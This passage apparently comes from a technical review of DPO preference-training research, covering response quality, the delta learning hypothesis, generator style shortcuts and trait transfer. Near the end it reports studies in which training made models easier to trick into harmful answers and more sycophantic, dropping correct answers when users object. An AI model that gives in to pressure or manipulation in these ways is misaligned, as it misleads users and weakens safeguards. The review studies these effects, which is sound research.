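Training a full model on the data produced a smaller benefit. On new pairs, the method that used the stated amounts favoured the better response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ordinary DPO. When pairs with larger stated amounts counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO was better on pairs that differed in style, so the new labels had mainly shifted what the model learned towards the differences that evaluators cared about most. The evaluators never had to pay the amounts they stated, and people may state different amounts when they are spending their own money.

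## Must the preferred response be good, or only better than the rejected one?

To improve a model by SFT, a developer needs better responses than the model already writes, because the model learns to imitate them. Preference training may not need such good responses. The DPO loss depends only on how the chosen response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's, so a model might learn as much from two mediocre responses as from two excellent ones. If so, developers would need neither expensive generators nor expensive judges, and they could train models on tasks for which nobody can yet write a good answer. Two groups tested this in 2025 on the same starting model, the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, and reached opposite conclusions.

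### The case for good chosen responses

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. For each prompt, they gathered five responses from several sources and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one series of runs, the rejected response was always the worst of the five and the chosen one ranged from low to best. In the other, the chosen response was always the best and the rejected one varied.

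These are the UltraFeedback results. The gap is the difference between the average reward scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The last column is the average score on GSM8K, IFEval, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
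| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |

Improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5, whereas changing the rejected responses moved it only between 33.6 and 36.5. Training on the pairs with the smallest gap, in which the best response was preferred to a high-quality one, gave a score of 33.6. Training on pairs in which a high-quality response was preferred to the worst one gave 30.9, although the gap in those pairs was more than twice as large. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well DPO can perform.

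This would explain why two ways of forming pairs are often found to give similar results. Given several candidates for a prompt, developers can pair the best with the worst, or the best with a random other candidate, as the Tülu 3 team did. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work by Khaki and others in which the two methods performed similarly on several tasks. Pan and colleagues also suggest that generating more candidates helps mainly because the best of many is likely to be better than the best of a few.

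The results are less regular than the paper describes. It reports that scores on every benchmark rise with the quality of the chosen response, but with UltraFeedback as the training data, GSM8K and IFEval scores both dip between low and medium quality. It reports no steady trend for the rejected response, but AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval scores all improve at every step as that response gets worse. The quality of the chosen and rejected responses is also much closer in importance outside AlpacaEval. On the other four benchmarks, better chosen responses added 2.9 points on average and worse rejected responses added about 2.

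On the smaller Open Assistant dataset, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 15.2 to 20.9 with better chosen responses and stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 when only the rejected responses changed. But training on any of the dataset's seven versions lowered the IFEval score from the starting model's 74.3, in the worst case to 66.5.

### Separating quality from the gap

When the rejected response stays fixed, a better chosen response also widens the quality gap, so the first series of runs cannot separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. In some comparisons, both responses improve and the gap stays nearly constant. In others, the chosen responses stay the same and worse responses replace the rejected ones.

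| What changes | Average score of chosen responses | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses improve, large gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
| Both responses improve, small gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Only the rejected response gets worse | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Only the rejected response gets worse | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

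Each one-point increase in reward score raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.3 to 4 points when both the preferred and rejected responses improved, but by less than 1 point when only the gap between them widened. MMLU and IFEval show the same pattern, with gains of 1.4 to 3.1 points from better responses and less than 1 point from a wider gap.

In another comparison, the paper attributes gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points to a wider gap "when chosen quality is constant", but the datasets with the wider gap also have better chosen responses, by 0.58 points of reward score in one case and 1.44 in the other. The last two rows of the table therefore give a better estimate of the gap's effect.

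Two features of the design may still make quality seem more important than it is. The five responses come from different sources, so a higher tier may contain more responses from particular models and reflect their style. All training runs also used the same settings, including a beta of 0.1, although the best settings can differ between datasets.

### The case for the gap

Geng and colleagues call the opposite view the delta learning hypothesis. It holds that, for some natural preference pairs, SFT on the chosen response would not help because the model already writes responses at least as good, but training on the comparison between the chosen and rejected responses still makes the model's responses better than the chosen one.

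They first tested this with a property that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. When they asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to include such headings, it produced 5.9 on average. They then trained it on responses with fewer headings than that.

| Training data | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
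| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

SFT reduced the number of headings in the model's responses towards three. DPO on pairs that differed by a single heading raised it to 81, and the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading. So a model can go far beyond anything in its preference data. Here it went further than anyone would want, because the pairs trained it to use more headings but contained nothing to show when to stop.

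General quality is harder to improve. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so no chosen response could be better than what the model already wrote. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. These changes fit the hypothesis, but a gain of 0.4 is small.

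In their main experiment, they tried to replace the Tülu 3 preference data while keeping its prompts and the starting model. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote every chosen response, and the 1.5B version wrote every rejected one. The larger model's response was assumed to be better, without anyone judging the pairs. GPT-4o later preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave about the same result (62.9).

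| Model | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses | 57.5 |
| Starting model + Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Starting model + original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |
| Starting model + Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Starting model + Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the original data, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The method also worked on another starting model, OLMo 2 7B, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the cheap pairs and to 54.8 with its official preference data.

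Qwen 3B and the starting model have equal averages, but their scores differ widely on some benchmarks. On MATH, Qwen 3B scores 63.1, the starting model 31.2, and the trained model 42.6. Qwen 3B is also well ahead on TruthfulQA, where the trained model also improved substantially. In these areas, the chosen responses were good compared with the starting model's own, so the improvement could come from ordinary imitation.

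The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B are a stricter test, since Qwen 1.5B averages 45.8, 11.4 points below the starting model. More than a third of the total gain comes from MATH, where Qwen 1.5B is again stronger than the starting model. But imitating Qwen 1.5B cannot explain the trained model's gains on GSM8K, where it rose from 76.0 to 79.8 while Qwen 1.5B scores 66.2, or on AlpacaEval 2, where it rose from 12.2 to 15.8 while Qwen 1.5B scores 7.2.

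### How large a gap, and which gaps do harm?

To see how much the size of the gap matters, Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible combinations, always treating the larger model's response as the preferred one. They measured each gap with GPT-4o's ratings on the five-point scale. The trained model's average score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

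They then grouped the datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and kept the best result from each group. Taking chosen responses from Qwen 3B instead of 1.5B helped, but once the chosen responses were about as good as the starting model's own, better ones added little. Keeping the best result from each group does not explain this, because it should have favoured the 72B model, which had six possible partners while the 3B model had only two. SFT, by contrast, helped only with responses from models stronger than the starting one, and even with responses from the 72B model it gained less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model.

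Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than it was before training. One preferred the 72B model's responses to the 32B model's, and the other preferred them to the 14B model's. In both cases, the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does the most damage when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour found in both.

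Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trace part of this fall to interference between pairs. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen response and a response similar to it became more probable, while the rejected one became less probable. After one step on a whole dataset, however, many chosen responses became less probable. Because responses in different pairs resemble one another, lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of a similar response chosen in another pair.

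The gap between preferred and rejected responses can also favor the wrong behavior. On tests of whether users can trick a model into answering harmful requests, the starting model's average resistance was 90.1. It fell to 74.7 after training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's, compared with 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen 3B is easier to trick than Qwen 1.5B, so training on these pairs may have made the model less resistant. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama 3B and 1B pairs also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists such tricks better than Llama 1B. The prompts, which all these datasets share, may be partly responsible.

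### How two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. Such a model amounts to a direction θ in a space with many dimensions, and it classifies a point by the side of a plane on which it lies. If θ* is the ideal direction, a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*:

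accuracy = 1 − angle/180°.

A student with 80% accuracy is 36° from the ideal. Suppose two teachers have accuracies of 70% and 60%, which puts them at 54° and 72°. For each point, the better teacher supplies the chosen label and the worse one the rejected label, and both may be wrong. On average, training moves the student in the direction

θ_c − θ_r,

where θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the better and the worse teacher, each with length 1. The part of this difference that points towards the ideal is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive simply because one teacher is better than the other, and the student's own accuracy doesn't enter into it.

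The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. These errors harm the student most when they point in the same direction as the student's own, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions because two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would improve the student.

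The improvement may be tiny, though. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, and a little over twice as much training takes it back below 80%. So the proof explains why the difference between two weak teachers can point in the right direction, but not how an 8-billion-parameter model gained six points. The proof also assumes the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from much the same text, so they probably share many mistakes, and subtracting one teacher from the other won't necessarily remove them.

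### Preference training in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tülu 3, adopted the method for a later family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its use on the Think models, which reason at length before they answer. Further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B had begun to make the developers' model worse, so they kept Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen ones, paired them with responses from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, and ran DPO on 200,000 prompts.

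The 7-billion-parameter model improved on 11 of the 17 reported scores. It rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 67.8 to 75.1 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. It fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on MATH and from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval. The chosen responses were useful when paired with rejected ones, even though training the model to imitate them no longer helped.

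This result supports the delta learning hypothesis's claim that a comparison can teach what imitation cannot, but not its claim that weak chosen responses are enough. The chosen responses here were probably strong, since even the smaller Qwen3 8B outscored the Olmo model on 16 of the 17 measures before preference training. Pan and colleagues would also expect good results from such data.

The developers used only two models because few open models produced visible reasoning, so they could not assemble a large pool of generators as they had for Tülu 3. They had more generators to choose from for the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning. For those models, they combined pairs based on model size with pairs labelled by a judge model, and found the two kinds complementary. They also found that training on too many pairs hurt performance, so they tuned the size of the dataset.

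### Do the two results conflict?

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe the findings about weak chosen responses as contrary to those of Pan and colleagues. The experiments do support different conclusions, but Theorem 4.3 of Pan and colleagues, the basis for the supposed ceiling, allows a model to surpass its chosen responses.

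For a given prompt, let π_c(y) be the probability that the chosen response is y, and π_r(y) the probability that the rejected response is y. Assume that the two responses are drawn independently. Now take any two responses, a and b. The data contain "a preferred to b" with frequency π_c(a)π_r(b), and "b preferred to a" with frequency π_c(b)π_r(a). If m is the policy's margin for a over b, these pairs contribute

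−π_c(a)π_r(b) · log σ(m) − π_c(b)π_r(a) · log σ(−m)

to the DPO loss. This is smallest when σ(m), the predicted chance that a wins, equals the share of these pairs that a does win. Solving for m gives

m = log(π_c(a)/π_r(a)) − log(π_c(b)/π_r(b)).

The margin is also the difference between the implied rewards of a and b, where the implied reward of y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The policy can therefore satisfy the condition for all pairs at once if the implied reward of every response equals log(π_c(y)/π_r(y)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives the theorem:

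π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_c(y)/π_r(y))^(1/β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, however good or bad it is.

Suppose every response is either good or bad. Good ones make up 60% of the chosen responses, 40% of the rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's responses. With beta at 1, good responses get a weight of 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75 and bad ones 0.5 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.33. The trained policy therefore gives good responses 0.75/(0.75 + 0.33) = 69% of the time, compared with 60% in the chosen data. Lowering beta to 0.5 squares both ratios and raises the share to 84%. Other starting points give the following results.

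| Good responses from the reference model | Among chosen | Among rejected | Beta | From the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 1 | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.5 | 69% |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 1 | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 1 | 80% |

In the third row, the policy exactly matches the chosen data. This happens whenever beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because π_r and π_ref then cancel and leave π(y) = π_c(y). Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, and they make a similar argument for training in which the current model writes the rejected responses. But they report that developers usually set beta between 0.03 and 0.1, and they used 0.1 themselves. The fourth row shows that a smaller beta is enough to make the policy better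 than the chosen data.

The fifth row is the situation that Geng and colleagues studied. The reference model is already better than the chosen data: 80% of its responses are good, compared with 60% of the chosen ones. SFT would pull it down towards 60%, but DPO raises it to 90%. In the last row, the chosen and rejected responses are equally good, and nothing changes. Similarly, the model's headings hardly changed when the chosen and rejected responses both had three.

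The two theorems even have the same form. If the log-probability of a response were a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ, then Theorem 4.3 would become

θ_policy = θ_ref + (θ_c − θ_r)/β.

This is the movement along θ_c − θ_r from the proof about two weak teachers, and 1/β sets how far the policy goes.

### Why better chosen responses can still help

Theorem 4.3 assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that minimises the loss exactly. Under these assumptions, with beta at 0.1, the model in the table's first example would end up giving good responses more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops long before that point, and real datasets contain more than two kinds of response.

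The percentages also don't show the limit that coverage sets, since the ratio in the theorem is 0/0 for a response that appears among neither the chosen nor the rejected responses. A better set of chosen responses may contain things the model rarely or never writes, such as a proof technique or a correct fact, and reweighting weaker responses would not supply them. The heading experiment got past this limit because a model can extrapolate from two headings to three and then to 81, but it is less clear that a model can extrapolate from two wrong proofs to a correct one.

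Quality may also affect how quickly a model learns. Training strengthens the model's preference for a response when that response wins more often than the model currently predicts. Kim and colleagues show that the size of this increase also depends on how often the response appears in the data. The model therefore learns to prefer good but rare responses slowly, even if every label is right.

They worked out the effect of better sampling in a simplified model whose responses are single numbers. The policy draws from a normal distribution, and responses closer to a target are better. Ordinary sampling compares two random draws, while best-of-K sampling compares the best of K draws with another random draw. The curvature of the loss indicates how much information the comparisons carry about the policy's mean. With ordinary sampling, it is proportional to 2. With best-of-K sampling, it is proportional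 to about 1 + δ² when δ is large, where δ is the distance between the policy's mean and the target in standard deviations. For a policy two standard deviations away and a large K, that is about 5. Near the target, the factor is at most about 1.5, so best-of-K sampling is more informative than ordinary sampling for a poor policy and less informative for one that is nearly right.

Kim and colleagues also tested the idea on the Tülu 3 SFT model with UltraFeedback prompts. They replaced the chosen responses with the reference model's best responses, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons against a policy trained on the original data. After a second round, with chosen responses from the improved policy, the new policy won 58.6% against the same baseline. Improving the chosen responses also widened the gap between them and the rejected ones, and the second round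 involved more training, so these modest gains don't show which factor matters.

### Why did the experiments disagree?

The two groups agree that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses beyond some size adds little. They disagree on whether chosen responses better than the model's own bring further gains. The starting model cannot explain this disagreement, since both groups used the same one, but several other differences between the studies could.

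One difference between the studies is how they measure performance. Pan and colleagues draw their conclusion mainly from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares whole answers. Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, most of which check whether an answer is correct. A change in style or detail can greatly change a model's AlpacaEval 2 score without making the model better at mathematics. Pan and colleagues found the largest benefits of higher-quality chosen responses on AlpacaEval 2.

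This does not explain everything, because the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B also did well on AlpacaEval 2. Training on them raised the starting model's score from 12.2 to 36.1, while training on the best and worst responses in the other study raised it from 12.7 to 36.5. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in the number of prompts and in how the models generated their test answers. Still, responses from a 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as responses that a much larger reward model had picked as the best of five.

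The training settings also differ. Geng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, beta and the amount of data separately for each dataset in their main experiment and reported the best of five random seeds. Pan and colleagues kept their settings fixed and averaged three runs. Tuning could have narrowed the gap between weak and strong data. The values of beta also differ more than they seem to, because Geng and colleagues divided log-probabilities by length. Their chosen responses from Qwen 3B averaged 709 tokens, so a beta of 5 corresponds to about 5/709 = 0.007 in ordinary DPO. A smaller beta lets the policy move further beyond its data.

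The two studies most likely disagree, though, because they covered different ranges of quality. Much of UltraFeedback comes from 2023 models such as Alpaca 7B and Llama 2, so many of the low and medium responses may have been worse than what the starting model writes. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen quality matters in that range, since Qwen 1.5B's responses helped less than their gap predicted. The studies would then conflict only in the upper tiers, where better chosen responses kept helping in one study and stopped helping in the other. Scoring both sets of responses and the starting model's own on a single scale would be a fairly easy way to check this, but nobody has done it.

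For now, a developer with access to good responses has little reason to avoid them, provided the rejected ones are clearly worse. The case for weak pairs is strongest where nothing better is available or judging is too expensive. Even then, the two models generating the responses will differ in more than quality. Curci and colleagues found that data from a single pair of models trained worse policies than data from a larger pool, because a policy can learn to recognise a generator's habits instead of the better answer.

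## Does it matter which models write the responses?

Language models differ in habits as well as quality. One may put its final answer in bold, while another writes longer paragraphs. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, these habits become spurious features. Curci and colleagues worked out how well a habit can predict the label, and several groups have trained models on such data to see what the models learn.

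### How a habit comes to predict the label

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let p_c be the share of the chosen generator's responses that contain one, and p_r the share for the rejected generator. Suppose someone has to guess which response in a pair is the chosen one from this feature alone. If only one response has a list, they pick that one. If both or neither do, they toss a coin. When the two generators write independently, the guess is right with probability

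p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)].

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has a list, and the bracket covers the coin tosses. Multiplying out leaves

accuracy = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

If the chosen generator uses lists in 80% of its responses and the rejected one in 30%, only the chosen response has a list in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. Both or neither have one in 38%, and the coin flip is right in half of those, so the total accuracy is 56% + 19% = 75%. The total stays the same even if the generators tend to use lists on the same prompts, because it depends only on the difference between their overall rates.

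Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change the 75%. Additional habits make the guess easier. If a second, unrelated feature occurs at the same rates, someone who counts both features guesses correctly about 85% of the time.

A predictive feature does harm only if training uses it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses this for a simplified policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features (up to a constant for each prompt). The features people care about and the spurious ones enter the DPO margin in the same way. Before training, every pair has a margin of zero, so the first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses. For the lists, this difference is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the chosen generator answers correctly 70% of the time and the rejected one 50%, the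 difference for correctness is 0.2, so the first step moves the weight on lists 2.5 times as far as the weight on correctness.

### When does a wider pool help?

If we now add an equal number of pairs from two other generators with the opposite habits, 30% of the chosen responses and 80% of the rejected ones in the new pairs have lists. Picking the response with a list is right in only 25% of these pairs. Across the whole dataset, it is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A large pool of generators has roughly this effect if a judge chooses between responses on quality, because responses from a model that often writes lists will sometimes be chosen and sometimes rejected.

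*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the style difference on purpose. The method trains on pairs that differ in factual accuracy and on pairs that differ only in style, with the style preference reversed in the second group. If a third of the pairs differ in accuracy, each style-only pair gets a weight of one half, so the two groups' style differences add up to zero at the start of training. The cancellation is exact only if the average style difference is the same size in both groups.

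Taking responses from many models does not remove a link between quality and another feature, such as length, if that link holds across the whole pool. If stronger models generally write longer answers, the longer answer will usually win however many models are used. In the unfiltered data for *Olmo 3*, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs from two fixed models. The judge may also favour the feature itself, and a wider pool then gives it more chances to do so.

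Opposite habits also have to cancel within each kind of task. If lists are more common in chosen responses for mathematics but in rejected responses for programming, they don't predict on average which response was chosen. But the policy's output depends on the prompt, so it can still learn a different shortcut for each kind of task.

The models in the pool also need to vary in ability. The Olmo 3 developers first tried improving an older judged dataset by replacing the models that wrote its responses with better ones, but the new data worked no better than the old. They suspect the new models were all too good for the chosen and rejected responses to differ meaningfully. When they changed the procedure to preserve a quality gap between the responses, the judged pairs clearly outperformed the old dataset.

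### One pair of generators against many

Curci and colleagues started with the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. Several models had written the responses, and a judge model had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, always treating the larger model's response as the better one. They did this with five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

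The original data raised the average score of the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The five single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best of them raised it by 0.67. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with data from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B than with the original data. Three of them ended below their starting scores.

The original data used both a judge and more generators, so this comparison cannot show which of the two mattered. To separate the two effects, Curci and colleagues built two datasets without a judge, each from a larger pool of models. In one, three large models wrote the chosen responses and four smaller ones wrote the rejected responses. In the other, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and labeled the response from the higher tier as chosen. The table gives the average change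 over seven benchmarks.

| Model trained | Single pairs | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original data, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For three of the four models, using nine generators closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap between single pairs and the original data. Much of this improvement came from IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points. Without IFEval, the nine-generator data did better than the single pairs for two models and worse for the other two.

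This is a weak test of variety, though. Only the three models in the middle tier wrote both chosen and rejected responses, so a policy could still learn to favour the habits of the top three and avoid those of the bottom three. The pools also differed from the single pairs in response quality, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

The evidence that chosen and rejected responses differ in style is more direct. Curci and colleagues described responses to GSM8K problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the marker before the final answer, excluding length. They then fitted a logistic regression to tell chosen from rejected responses. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one (50% for random guessing), was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair selected as an extreme case.

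In some of the data, length also helped distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset. But length can't fully explain the lower scores, because the OLMo 2 pairs also lowered OLMo 2 1B's average, even though the chosen response was longer in less than half of them.

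During training, the policies gave the chosen response the higher implied reward more often in the single-pair data than in the original data, a difference of about 27%. The single-pair labels were easier to predict, but training on them improved benchmark results less. This would be expected if the policies were relying on style, although a large, consistent difference in quality would also make labels easy to predict. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style features and train again. They considered this impractical because the relevant features vary between subjects and can't all be listed in advance.

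Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tried removing suspected shortcuts from safety data. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same 10,000 safety prompts, varied which models wrote the responses, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The requests succeeded 54% of the time on average when GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. The average was 22% when a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of 11 models, and lowest, at 14%, when the model being trained wrote both responses.

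With GPT-4o's responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses with almost no overlap. Part of the difference may still come from the labels, because the reward model compared the responses in the pool, but nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was the safer one.

The attempt to remove shortcuts used a similar dataset, with chosen responses from an existing human-labelled collection. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses lowered the success rate only from 51% to 49%. Cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses left it at 53%. If the model was using a shortcut, it wasn't length, formatting or relevance alone. The source of the responses made almost no difference on general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those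 benchmarks would have missed the problem.

### Why did two-model data work elsewhere?

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that training on responses from two small Qwen 2.5 models improved the 8B SFT version of Tülu 3 as much as training on the original judged data. The Tülu model gained about 9 points on average on the four benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used for OLMo 2 1B, so the choice of benchmarks does not explain the difference.

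How the responses were generated doesn't explain it either. Curci and colleagues sampled at a low temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's responses less varied. But the Llama pairs that worked for Geng and colleagues came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so varies even less.

How researchers handle very long responses may matter more. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that reached the length limit. Geng and colleagues suspect that their smaller models sometimes repeated themselves up to that limit, which would explain why rejected responses were longer on average than chosen ones (777 tokens versus 709 for their best pair). Such failures widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, and they discourage the trained model from simply preferring longer responses. By discarding them, Curci and colleagues may have removed some of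 the most useful comparisons.

Training settings probably explain part of the difference too. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data often did severe damage at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and they lowered their search range only after their first experiments. Geng and colleagues searched lower rates from the start of their main experiment. But Curci and colleagues' later runs used rates as low as 10⁻⁸, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain every failure.

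The model being trained also seems to matter. Responses from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised OLMo 2 1B's score by only 0.67 points, yet the same two generators supplied useful data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains for a larger model, the reasoning model Nemotron 8B, trained on mathematics problems with chosen responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model. It improved about as much as it did with pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose answers a program or a judge model had checked. Taking the chosen responses from stronger models made little difference to mathematics results but kept improving results in science and programming.

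Three of the models that Curci and colleagues trained also had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and single-pair data did not help them much. But even the original data raised these models by only 0.5 to 1.8 points, so they had little to gain from any of the datasets. The obvious next test would be to train a small and a large SFT model on the same single-pair data with the same settings, which none of these studies did.

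A small improvement after DPO is also weak evidence that a model learned what the labels were meant to teach. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took both responses from one model and varied which of them had the correct answer. Nemotron's average math score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four versions, including the one that trained it to prefer wrong answers to right ones. But when Geng and colleagues reversed the preferences, their model's score fell, so this doubt applies less to their gains.

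### A trait that no single pair shows

A generator can also pass on behaviour unrelated to style. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook proved it wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of these challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer.

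The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model's rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Its preference data contained 125,000 pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 longer conversations. When Blank and colleagues trained separately on the first two sets, the judged pairs gave a rate of 21%, and the pairs from the two Qwen3 models gave 38% in the detailed results (35% in the paper's main text).

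Qwen3 32B itself gave in to only 13.6% of the challenges, so imitation can't explain a rate of 38%. But Qwen3 0.6B gave in to just 0.6%, about a twentieth as often. The theorem from the previous section, which makes a response's ideal implied reward log(π_c/π_r) plus a constant, suggests why this ratio matters. If the chosen generator shows a trait at rate s_C and the rejected one at rate s_R, the pairs reward the trait by roughly

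ln(s_C / s_R).

To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of generators. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. These are some of the results, all for the same SFT model, which started at a rate of 12.5%.

| Chosen generator (rate) | Rejected generator (rate) | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
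| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

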